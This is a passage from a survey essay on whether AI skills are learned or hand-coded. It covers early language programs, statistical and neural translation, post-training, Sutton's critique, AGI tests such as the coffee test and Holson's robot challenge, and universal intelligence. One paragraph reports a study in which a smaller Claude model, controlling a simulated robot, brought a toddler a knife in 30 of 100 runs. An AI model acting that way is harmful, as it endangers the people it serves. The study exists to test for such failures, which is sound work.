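Winograd deliberately limited SHRDLU to one subject because he believed that a computer can't deal sensibly with language unless it understands what the conversation is about. He gave an example that was far beyond the program. City councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", or "because they advocated revolution". "They" refers to the councilmen in the first version and the women in the second, and a reader needs to know about councilmen and revolutionaries to tell which. The grammar could be reused for a new subject, and Winograd reported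 that his language programs had already found other uses. But somebody had to write the new facts and word meanings, including new senses of old words, such as "support" when political blocs support countries rather than blocks supporting pyramids.

### Counting words in two languages

Winograd thought early machine translation had failed because the computer had no knowledge of what the text was about. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM instead blamed weak computers and a shortage of machine-readable text for holding back the statistical approach that Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949.

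To translate a French sentence, their program looked for the English sentence that maximises:

```
P(English) × P(French | English)
```

This formula has the same form as the speech recogniser's. The first factor is higher for good English, and the second is higher for English that a translator might have turned into this French.

The second factor depends on word-pair probabilities, which a program can estimate from translated text without a dictionary. A made-up example has only two sentence pairs, "the house / la maison" and "the flower / la fleur". At the start, every French word is an equally likely translation of every English word. In each round, the program splits the credit for each French word among the English words in the same sentence pair, in proportion to the current probabilities. It then adds up the credit for each word pair and rescales the totals so that the probabilities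 for each English word sum to 1.

| | the → la | the → maison | house → la | house → maison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After round 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After round 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| After round 3 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

"La" appears in both sentence pairs, so "the" becomes more strongly linked to it than to any other word. "House" is then the better match for "maison". With more rounds, the probabilities of the correct word pairs approach 1.

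Brown and colleagues estimated translation probabilities from 40,000 sentence pairs in the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, starting with equal probabilities for 9,000 words in each language. Their program gave "the" a probability of 0.610 of being translated as "le" and 0.178 as "la". It also estimated how many French words each English word produces, and "not" usually produced two, as in "ne ... pas". The most probable translation of "hear" was "bravo", at 0.992, because English-speaking members shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!" No linguist would have put that translation in a dictionary, since it is right for parliament and wrong nearly everywhere else. This program too was limited to a narrow domain, though its limits came from the data.

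In a test on 73 new sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 English words, 48% of the translations were acceptable, and only four sentences matched the official translation exactly. Correcting the output took 60% fewer keystrokes than typing the translations from scratch. The program had no way to connect "va", "vais" and "vont", all forms of the French verb "to go", so what it learned about one did not help it translate the others. Although it translated poorly, the program was rather good support for the argument from learning to generality, because the same procedure could start on any two languages with a large collection of translations between them.

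### From translation to predicting the next word

Neural translation replaced the tables of word pairs with one network that engineers train from end to end. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, describe the *encoder-decoder* design that researchers developed for it. An encoder reads the input one symbol at a time and produces a list of numbers for each symbol in its context. A decoder then writes the output one symbol at a time:

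```
P(output | input) = Πᵢ P(yᵢ | y₁ ... yᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)
cᵢ = Σₖ αₖ hₖ
```

Here *yᵢ* is the next output symbol, *hₖ* is the encoder's list of numbers for input symbol *k*, and the weights αₖ set how much each input symbol counts at this step. When the decoder is about to write "house", for example, the weight might be 0.9 on "maison" and 0.1 on "la". The network computes these weights, known as *attention*, without being told which words match. Because the network represents every word as a list of numbers, training can give "va" and "vont" similar lists, so that what it learns about one helps with the other.

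If we leave out the input sentence, what remains is a language model:

```
P(w₁ ... wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × ... × P(wₙ | w₁ ... wₙ₋₁)

loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ ... wᵢ₋₁)
```

Each word in the training text adds the same kind of loss as a photograph does for an image classifier, with the actual next word as the correct category. This is called the *next-token objective*, where a token is a word or part of a word.

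Brown and colleagues had written down the first of these two formulas in 1990, but they could not count how often every long history occurs, so their model used only one preceding word. Its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 78 equally likely words. A version they were preparing, which used two preceding words, reduced this to about 9. Modern language models are mostly transformers, which update each token using information from the earlier ones, and they can use many thousands of words of context.

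The objective needs no translations or labels, because the next word in any text serves as the correct answer. It also rewards a model for knowledge that nobody set out to teach. To give "hole" a high probability in "she pulled the pin out of the carrot, which now had a small", a network needs some information about what pins do to carrots. Davis and Marcus had used such facts to show how much a programmer would have to write down. Networks learn many of them from text in which people mention them in passing.

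### The past-tense contest

Psychologists argued about whether a network could learn even one rule of grammar long before language models were useful. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network to turn the sounds of a verb into the sounds of its past tense. Every input unit was connected to every output unit. Training slightly raised the weights from active inputs to an output unit that was wrongly off, and slightly lowered them if the unit was wrongly on. The network contained no rule for adding "-ed" and no list of exceptions, yet it went through a stage of making errors like those of children, who say "came" at first, then "comed" or "camed", then "came" again.

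Pinker and Prince replied in 1988 with a long critique, *On Language and Connectionism*. They thought people do have a rule for regular verbs and memorise the irregular ones. Both sides used the same test of 72 regular verbs that the network had not been trained on. The network could give several answers for one verb, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and an answer counted if its strength was above 0.2.

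| What the network gave | Verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and a wrong one | 12 |
| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| Nothing above 0.2 | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland excluded the six verbs with no answer and counted 60 successes out of 66, or 91%. Pinker and Prince counted everything outside the top row as a failure, which gives 24 failures out of 72, or 33%. They considered 20 of the failures serious. The network gave no answer for "jump", and its answers included "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured".

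Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that in a classic experiment, young children had produced the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51% of the time. Pinker and Prince answered that such experiments underestimate children, that children improve as they grow up, and that no adult has trouble with the past tense of "soak". Their explanation of the network's errors was more important. A rule applies to any verb stem, whatever it sounds like. The network could represent only links between particular sounds, not "any stem", so it could fail on a verb that didn't resemble the ones it was trained on.

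They also showed that the child-like stages came partly from the order of the training examples, since the network was trained first on mostly irregular verbs and then on many regular ones. Some of the network's problems came from a hand-designed part. Rumelhart and McClelland represented each word by its overlapping groups of three sounds. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight) contain exactly the same groups, so no amount of training could have enabled the network to tell them apart.

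In 2018, Kirov and Cotterell trained an encoder-decoder network to form English past tenses from about 3,200 example verbs. It read each verb's sounds in order and had no built-in knowledge of phonology. It got about 99% of unseen regular verbs right, but only 29% of unseen irregular ones, and most of those were verbs from its training with a prefix added, such as "retell" and "retold". Its other answers for irregular verbs were regular forms such as "throwed", which people also tend to produce for verbs they don't know. A rival program that works out explicit rules from examples got 100% of the regular verbs right and none of the irregular ones. The network also made a few strange errors, such as "thun" for "thinned".

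That settled whether a network can learn the past tense, but not whether it learns it as people do. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same design repeatedly from different random starting weights. Every copy was nearly perfect on its training verbs. But for regular forms of invented verbs, the correlation between a copy's answers and people's ranged from 0.15 to 0.56, and even the pooled answers of 50 copies matched people's answers less closely than those of the older rule-based program did.

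Both sides of the contest relied on learning, so it is less directly about hand-engineering than it looks. Pinker and Prince sketched a learner that forms rules by comparing pairs like "walk" and "walked", and the rule-based program in the later studies also learned its rules. The two sides disagreed about the learner's prior and about how it stores what it has learned.

### What current models do with grammar and meaning

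Invented words are still a useful test because a model can't have memorised them. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports that language models inflect invented words more accurately in languages with more speakers, and that the number of speakers predicts accuracy better than the complexity of the grammar does. This is probably because larger communities produce more text. Children in small communities still master their language's grammar, so models evidently still depend more than children do on the amount of data.

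In Spanish, some irregular verbs share an unusual stem across certain forms, as in "pongo" and "ponga" from "poner", to put. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares small transformers with 107 Spanish speakers who had seen two forms of an invented verb and supplied a third. The transformers learned the pattern in real verbs, but none extended it to invented ones as the speakers did. A newer architecture alone has therefore not closed the gap Corkery and colleagues found. The result doesn't show that large models would fail in the same way, because these transformers were trained only for this task.

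Programs handle meaning far better than they did in SHRDLU's time. Researchers built a test from sentence pairs like Winograd's councilmen example, and by 2019 a trained language model got about 90% of it right. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reading the problems and writing the proofs in ordinary language, and models have since gone well beyond school competitions. Winograd's practical test was whether a program could use knowledge of a subject to work out what a sentence means. Current models do this across far more subjects than anyone could have written programs for, though it is still debatable whether they understand as a person does.

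### What people still supply

Before training starts, engineers choose a method for splitting text into tokens and set the vocabulary size. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so "e" and "d" soon become "ed". The merges are therefore learned from data, even though the method is designed by hand. One side effect is that a model asked to count the letters in "strawberry" may receive the word as two or three tokens, without direct access to its letters.

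People also choose the text that models are trained on. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI reduced 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes, partly with a classifier that favoured pages resembling a collection the company already trusted. It then gave Wikipedia a share of the training much larger than its share of the text.

The result of pretraining continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant, and here the human contribution is easiest to see. For InstructGPT, in 2022, about 40 contractors wrote example answers for OpenAI to train on, and then ranked answers that the model had produced. A second network, the reward model, learned to give a higher score *r* to the answer people preferred:

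```
loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))       σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)
```

If the preferred answer scores 1 point higher, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, compared with a loss of 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to produce answers with high scores. After this training, which used a modest amount of human judgment, people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many (175 billion).

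Companies also write documents describing how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and use them in training. Like Winograd's programs, these are instructions written by people, but they have no effect unless the model already understands ordinary language. Turing expected a machine's teacher to need such instructions as well as rewards.

### Sutton's objection

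Language models do not clearly confirm or violate Sutton's bitter lesson. They run on vast amounts of computation, as he recommended, but use most of it to learn from what people have written. Sutton himself took the critical side in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*.

Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, while an agent that learns from experience acts and finds out what happens. He thinks intelligence requires a goal, and that predicting the next token doesn't count as one because the prediction has no effect on the world. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right thing to say, so nothing that happens in a conversation can show that the model was wrong. He also rejects the suggestion that imitation gives a model useful prior knowledge for later experience to build on, because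 he thinks knowledge must be checkable and, without a goal, there is nothing to check it against. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models eventually.

Patel replied that people imitate too. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of hunting seals in the Arctic, which takes so many steps that nobody could work them all out alone, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels. In a follow-up on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argued that imitation is a kind of reinforcement learning in which each episode lasts one token, and that it can prepare a model to learn from real results.

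I think Sutton's claim about prediction is too strong when applied to text. A model that correctly predicts the outcome in a laboratory report has predicted something about the world, even though a person wrote the report. But the model didn't choose the experiment, and it usually can't run another one to check its prediction.

Patel's best reply was that laboratories now add reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, is a clean example because the company skipped the written demonstrations. The model attempts each problem several times. An attempt earns 1 point if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, apart from a small reward for using the required format, and training compares it with the other attempts:

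```
advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation
```

If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so training makes the steps in the correct attempts more likely. Nobody shows the model how to solve the problem. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 16% to over 70%, and it began to check and revise its own work.

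This answers the complaint that language models have no goal and no way to be wrong. It also supports Patel's view of imitation as a starting point, because a model that never got a problem right would earn no reward to learn from. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch, R1-Zero had already been trained on an enormous amount of mathematics written by people. Its answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek put some written demonstrations back into the training of the main R1 model.

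Sutton told Patel that mathematics is a special case. Its consequences follow from known rules, as in planning, whereas the consequences of actions in the physical world must be learned. Programming falls between the two. A model can run its code, get an unexpected error and try something else, and training can reward it when the code passes its tests. By most standards this is experience, though people generally still choose the tasks and decide what counts as passing.

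His colleague Khurram Javed pursued this last point in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Laboratories also train models on *synthetic data*, which programs generate, and Javed asked who would generate it if all the engineers went on holiday. When an interviewer mentioned self-driving cars that learn mostly in simulation, he asked how many engineers had built and repaired the simulator. In the same conversation, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson, because they scaled extremely well with computation but he expects the finite supply of human text to limit them.

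Sutton's other complaint is that a model's weights don't change while people use it. A model can adapt within a conversation, and some assistants keep notes about their users, but neither normally changes the weights. Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from experience before release, but that learning then stops, whereas a person in a new job keeps learning.

The source of a system's knowledge is the most awkward part of the objection for judging generality. Deep Blue could play a good opening because grandmasters had worked it out beforehand. A language model that answers a textbook question may likewise be relying on a solution that somebody worked out and published, even though nobody programmed the answer. Its success is then partly evidence of that person's understanding, which was the reason for discounting hand-written programs. A published solution can't explain the same model's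 success on a problem that nobody had solved.

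## Tests that hand-coded systems were meant to fail

A system with hand-coded skills can look as capable as one that learned them. Since 2005, several researchers have proposed tests in which hand-coding would not be enough. Some chose tasks so varied that nobody could write a program for each, and others hid the tasks from the programmers.

### Jobs and child-level goals

Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI, proposed the *employment test* in 2005. The Foresight Institute quotes him as measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of jobs included paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher and marriage counselor. He expected colleagues to object that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and answered that human-level AI has to mean automating them all, since humans do them all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What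 is AGI?* notes that he later asked only whether machines could do the jobs, not whether they had taken them over, because many jobs disappear for other reasons.

The fraction of jobs that machines can do doesn't by itself exclude hand-coding. If a thousand companies each wrote a program for one job, the score would rise as much as if a single machine had learned all thousand. Nilsson addressed this by also urging researchers to build "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach any of thousands of jobs, rather than special-purpose ones. But an examiner can't tell from the number of jobs which approach the builders took. MIRI warns that a researcher in the 1960s might have taken a driverless car as proof of general intelligence, but Google's car relied on "cheats" such as very precise maps made in advance.

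Language models can now do much of the work of the proofreaders and programmers on Nilsson's list, but much less of the work of the roofers' helpers. OpenAI's GDPval, one of the closest things to an ongoing measure of progress on such jobs, covers tasks from 44 occupations, but only work done on a computer.

CNET's *Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (2007) lists four goals Brooks set for machines: recognising objects as well as a 2-year-old, following speech as well as a 4-year-old, using their hands as deftly as a 6-year-old, and understanding other people as well as an 8-year-old. He explained these goals at length in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now*. A 2-year-old can recognise an oddly shaped chair as a chair, judge whether a rock would do as a seat, and recognise giraffes for life after seeing one drawing. A 6-year-old can tie shoelaces, eat with chopsticks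 and pick up a cat safely. An 8-year-old understands that someone who left the room before a toy was moved will look for it in the wrong box.

Brooks refused to turn these goals into tests because he expected people to game them. He wanted informed people to judge a system after spending a long time with it and with children of the right age. His goals exclude narrow systems, whether learned or hand-engineered, but he did not want to exclude hand-engineering itself. He thought researchers would reach the goals sooner by building in some modules, such as the ability to see an object's true colour in changing light. He also asked enthusiasts for learning whether they would like the tax office to replace its spreadsheets with a network trained on millions of examples.

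His distrust of tests has held up well for social understanding. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did about as well as people on stories like the one about the toy. A year earlier, Tomer Ullman had shown that trivial changes, such as making the container transparent, could make an older model fail. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) found a gap between talking and acting when they tested Claude models in six everyday situations. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5, one of the smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate is a poor guide to how often this would happen in real homes, but an examiner who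 had read only the text answers would have badly overrated the model.

### The roadmap workshop

The most systematic attempt to devise such tests came from a workshop that Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. One participant, J. Storrs Hall, described it in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. The group first looked for tasks that a general intelligence could do but that no hand-coded, narrow program could. Many considered Turing's imitation game, the obvious candidate, too hard. They also thought it tested the wrong thing, because the machine has to deceive a judge as well as be intelligent.

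In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues give Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an example of what they wanted their tests to exclude. Using Watson's technology for insurance would have required engineers to reprogram much of it and people to score new data by hand. They compare this to performing brain surgery on a person for every new kind of task.

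The workshop group borrowed a list of requirements from John Laird and Robert Wray, who study *cognitive architectures*, or designs for a whole mind. The first requirement, R0, originally read "fixed structure for all tasks". The group changed it to say that new tasks do not require reprogramming of the agent. Under the new wording, a system may alter its own structure, even drastically, as long as the programmer does not make the changes. The group also required an open environment, so that the agent could not rely on a fixed library of objects and events.

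R0 is easy to state but hard to check from outside, so the group described scenarios in which a system that violated it would probably fail. In the video-game scenario, the system has to learn a wide range of games, including some that its developers have not heard of before the competition. It receives only the picture and sound, with no access to the game's code, and operates the ordinary controls. The score serves as pleasure or pain. It has to work out by experiment what kind of game it is playing. The group thought even *Pong*, which has little more than two bats and a ball, might be too hard for a first game.

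Other scenarios put the system in a preschool, a reading class or a high school. One preschool task requires the agent to learn to build a particular structure, such as a pyramid of blocks, faster with spoken instruction, imitation and reward than with imitation and reward alone. A system hand-coded to build pyramids would fail, even if it built them well, because instruction would make no difference to it.

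But the group did not insist that everything be learned. Some scenarios could bypass vision and fine motor control by using a rough substitute or even a person. In the high-school scenario, the agent lives in a virtual classroom, and equipment or hidden staff convert what the real teacher and students do into symbols, so the agent never has to process video, recognise speech or keep its balance. The group wanted researchers to be able to study reasoning without waiting for better robots, and some members preferred to start with language and logic anyway.

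For the workshop group, an agent with hand-engineered vision could still count as progress if it learned its school lessons. This matters to anyone who wants to measure progress by learned perception and movement, because good school results would not reflect the abilities that Moravec thought hardest. Today's language models are close to such an agent, since they can work through textbooks and answer exam questions, while robots still struggle with rubbish bags.

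The group also worried that a long list of tasks would invite what they called a "big switch statement", a collection of narrow programs with a simple selector that picks the right one for each task. Their main answer was that many of the tasks involve learning, so each narrow program would have to learn a great deal. They also suggested drawing the environment from a broad class, such as any preschool rather than a particular one. They did not think this gave a precise measure of progress. But they thought a system that did well on tasks covering half of their competency areas, in several scenarios, would justify a claim of very substantial progress, and one that covered 90% would be close to general intelligence.

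### Why a cup of coffee

Hall himself contributed the coffee test, also called the Wozniak test because Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak had doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot starts at the front door, where it must knock or ring and explain itself to a householder who has no connection with its makers. It then has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee as the householder likes it, and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

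Hall thought programmers could hand-code most of the skills and give the robot a database of every coffeemaker on the market. But he argued that kitchens, containers and machines vary so much that programming all the movements would be prohibitively expensive, and it "would be much cheaper simply to build a coffeemaker into the robot". The only economical way to pass was therefore to build a robot that could learn any similar chore.

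A simple calculation shows where the argument is strong. Let *H* be the cost of hand-coding a chore, *L* the cost of developing a general learner, and *d* the cost of teaching it one chore:

```
hand-coding n chores  =  n × H
teaching n chores     =  L + n × d
```

If *H* is $10 million, *L* is $200 million and *d* is $0.5 million, hand-coding costs $10 million for coffee alone and the learner costs $200.5 million. For 50 chores, hand-coding costs $500 million and the learner $225 million. The learner becomes cheaper at the 22nd chore, so cost favours learning only if someone wants many chores done. Hall's remark about the built-in coffeemaker covers the case of a single chore. A built-in coffeemaker would not pass the test, which requires the householder's own equipment, but it would give customers their coffee, so there would be no commercial reason to hand-code the skill.

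A company might still hand-code a system to pass the coffee test for the publicity. IBM paid a team for years to write chess knowledge into Deep Blue, though few customers needed a chess champion. The learned system's advantage also depends on *d*, the effort of teaching it a new chore. If every new chore needs a huge collection of demonstrations, *d* approaches *H*, the effort of hand-coding the chore, and the advantage disappears.

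Hall made the best case against treating hand-coding as a dead end. In the Foresight Institute's *AI*, he wrote that programmers were already close to being able to write the specific skills a typical person could learn. If they wrote all the basic skills, the skills for choosing among them, and suitable ways of representing knowledge, the result would be "equivalent to a dull but functional human". It could learn some new things up to a built-in limit, which he said quite a few people also have. No one had built it because the result wouldn't justify the enormous coordinated effort required.

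The two arguments are consistent, because in both the obstacle is money. The coffee test therefore excludes hand-coding only while programming is expensive. Language models have made programming much cheaper, which makes the test a weaker filter.

### Games the programmers had not tuned for

A test can also control what designers see beforehand. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) did this with games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. Other people had made the games for human players, so the team could not have shaped them to suit its own methods. Researchers were to adjust their programs on only five games. The team then drew 50 test games at random from 123 suitable ones. Ideally, researchers would run each program on the test games once and not change it afterwards.

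The first experiments showed why it was useful to test agents on games that had not been used for tuning. The agents learned by reinforcement, but from features that people had designed. One set of features, called DISCO, picked out objects on the screen, sorted them into classes and recorded their positions and speeds. On *Asterix*, one of the five tuning games, DISCO scored 755, against 987 for the best set of features. From the tuning games alone, its designers might have thought the idea worked, but on *Zaxxon*, a test game, it scored 70 against 3,365.

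The split applies only to the designers, because each agent practised from scratch on every test game for 5,000 rounds of up to five minutes, or as much as 417 hours of play. Good results therefore show that a training procedure carries over to new games (step 3 of the argument from learning to generality), not that a trained agent does. The test also didn't require learning. Bellemare and colleagues tried two hand-written search methods that used the console's emulator to look ahead, and together these did better than all the learning agents on 49 of 55 games.

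In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) described how diverse the evaluation methods had become. They also pointed out that the games ran identically every time, so an agent could succeed by memorising a sequence of button presses without looking at the screen. Such an agent's skill is entirely learned, but it would fail if an enemy appeared a moment late. They proposed having the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent chose.

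In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games then in common use. But researchers had been improving their methods on those games for years, so hardly any were unseen in the original sense. ARC-AGI-3, a more recent set of interactive puzzles, is closer to the roadmap's stricter idea of games that the developers don't know.

### Requiring a single system

The forecasting site Metaculus needed a definition of general AI precise enough for people to forecast when it would arrive. Its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four tasks: a Turing test, pronoun puzzles like Winograd's councilmen, the mathematics section of the SAT college entrance exam, and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Programs had already done well at some tasks of this kind separately, so the question requires one unified system to do all four. The system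 must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report on its progress during the game. Separate programs tied together would not count.

The rule about unity directly addresses the big switch statement, although its boundary is blurred. A language model that hands the game over to a separate game-playing program, reads its log and describes its progress would sound unified. A unified system could also, in principle, be full of hand-written rules. The question limits learning more clearly than it limits hand-coding. The system's training data must contain fewer than ten SAT exams, and it must explore all 24 of the game's rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. These limits exclude a narrow learner with unlimited practice, which the rule about unity alone would allow.

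In mid-2025 the median forecast for this question was February 2027. A harder version also requires a single unified system, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* repeats its criteria. The Turing test in this version lasts two hours, includes images and audio, and has judges who are trying to expose the machine. To count as general AI, the system must also be able to physically assemble a complicated model car from instructions.

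### Robots in unfamiliar kitchens

Several robots can now do parts of the coffee test. In 2025 a team at the University of Edinburgh presented a robot arm that makes coffee in a busy kitchen. According to The Engineer, it takes spoken instructions, looks for a mug, and works out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms. That last ability is very close to what Hall wanted, but an arm can't ring a doorbell or carry the cup to another room. Memo, a robot from Sunday Robotics, moves on wheels. TechSpot watched it fill and tamp the coffee for an espresso, though in a demonstration kitchen in Mountain View.

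Evidence on how robots perform in unfamiliar homes has improved since π0.5 tidied some in 2025. Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) reports that Apple trained a system called HALO in 1,000 virtual homes, and its robot then succeeded 91% of the time in real interiors it had not seen before. By October, a San Francisco company was offering humanoids as a cleaning service for cluttered homes, according to Frandino's *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (2026).

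However, a robot that works in a stranger's home may not be using its own skill. *Present-Day Developments* (De La Cruz, 2026) describes a woman in San Francisco who tried a humanoid housekeeper from Tau Robotics at $30 an hour and thought it did a solid job, but a person was controlling it remotely. The workshop group had allowed humans to stand in for the parts of a scenario they were not testing. Here, the person supplied the ability that the coffee test is meant to measure.

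### Holson's household challenge

Benjie Holson's challenge of September 2025 instead targeted robots that learn from demonstration. He thought they could already fold laundry this way, and he wanted tasks that would force roboticists to invent something new. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, he listed the weaknesses he saw in the method: operators could not feel forces through the robot, had little control over single fingers, had no sense of touch, and managed a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres. He chose 15 chores to expose these weaknesses, in five events with a bronze, silver and gold task each. Using a key requires precision and force, peeling an orange requires strong, exact fingertips, and opening a self-closing door towards itself requires the robot to use its whole body.

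The robot had to work by itself, in one uncut video at normal speed, and take no more than ten times as long as Holson had. He excluded industrial orange peelers but not hand-written programs. He had once hand-programmed a robot to get through a self-closing door, but the robot took more than four minutes and needed a special doorstop.

Holson expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more, and had guessed 3 to 10 years for hanging up a dress shirt. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 tasks within months. It did not complete the shirt task, because the robot's gripper was too wide for the sleeve, and it peeled the orange only with a tool, which the rules forbade. Holson was most surprised that the robots had no force sensors. Given enough demonstrations, they could spread peanut butter by using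 wrist cameras to see how their rubber fingers and the bread deformed.

The tasks did not serve Holson's purpose, because more demonstrations were enough to solve them without a new method. This is evidence for learning as an approach, and it also suggests that it is hard to predict what a task requires. He has since set harder challenges, beginning with catching a thrown egg.

The successes were also narrower than the list of tasks suggests. Physical Intelligence trained its model separately for each task, so the result is like the workshop's big switch statement, with learned programs in place of written ones. These programs all built on the same robot pretraining, and a comparison model without it completed only 9% of the steps on average, against 72%. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might still make the robot fail. He has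 cut his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six, but no further, because reliability takes so long to achieve. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, still described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks for robots in December 2026, more than a year after Holson had judged towels to be within reach.

### Whether demonstrations count as learning

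The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a man who trains a coffee-making robot by remote control and can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee. The people who designed these tests may not have had this kind of training in mind when they wrote about learning.

They differed in how much practice they would accept:

| Test or goal | Practice it allows |
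|---|---|
| Employment test | Teaching and learning, with no stated limit |
| Brooks's object recognition | One example of a giraffe |
| Coffee test | Hall's guess for a ten-year-old: a week of being shown and practising, in varied homes |
| Arcade Learning Environment | 5,000 rounds per game in the first experiments |
| Metaculus's weaker question | Fewer than ten SAT exams, under 100 hours of the Atari game |
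| Holson's challenge | No limit |

Some of them clearly accept copying a teacher. Nilsson wanted teachable systems, and Hall thought an AI would be useful even if it learned only by imitation. The number of hours is not decisive either. Physical Intelligence's nine hours or less for most tasks is far below Hall's week, but its model had much earlier robot data to build on, just as a ten-year-old has ten years of experience.

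R0 is harder to satisfy. The workshop group said the agent must make the changes itself, but at Physical Intelligence, people decided what the robot would learn, recorded the examples and ran the training that altered its weights. The robot still meets the requirement if "reprogramming" means writing code, because nobody wrote new code for the sock or the key. Skild's S1 fits the group's intention better, if its results hold up, because it attempts a job after one video with its weights unchanged.

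The other difficulty is how well each lesson transfers to new settings. Hall's ten-year-old can make coffee in the vast majority of homes after that week. Holson estimates that each step towards generality takes a robot about ten times as much data, so nine hours for one sock on one table could become 90 hours for varied socks and 900 for varied rooms. At that rate a company can still pass the coffee test by paying for enough data, but it has to pay for more to teach the robot to make tea. Hall wanted a robot that could learn any similar chore, and a fair test would be to give it a week, after it had served the coffee, to learn something its makers had not chosen.

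## Formal measures that subtract what the designer supplied

The coffee test gives a pass or a fail. An examiner needs a number to say how much of the credit for a pass belongs to the robot's builders, or to compare two robots that both passed. Researchers have proposed several formulas, but they disagree about whether to include the builders' contribution.

### Reward across every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this description. An agent π then has the score:

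```
Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)      summed over all computable environments μ
```

*V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. *K* is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation of what they have seen.

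A made-up example with only three environments shows how the score behaves:

| Environment | *K* | Weight | Chess specialist | Simple learner | Two hand-written programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the left button | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Press whichever button lights up | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chess | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | | 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.375 |

The chess specialist scores badly because it can do only one complicated thing. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter ranked Deep Blue below a very basic agent that just keeps a table of which actions led to reward. But the best agent in the example has learned nothing. Its designer wrote one program for each of the two simple environments, and the formula has no term for where a skill came from. Built-in knowledge even raises the score slightly, since an agent that already knows what to do loses no reward while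 learning.

Hand-coding fails under this measure only because there are too many environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the score depends almost entirely on the rest. There could still be about 10³⁰ of these simpler environments, far more than anyone could write programs for.

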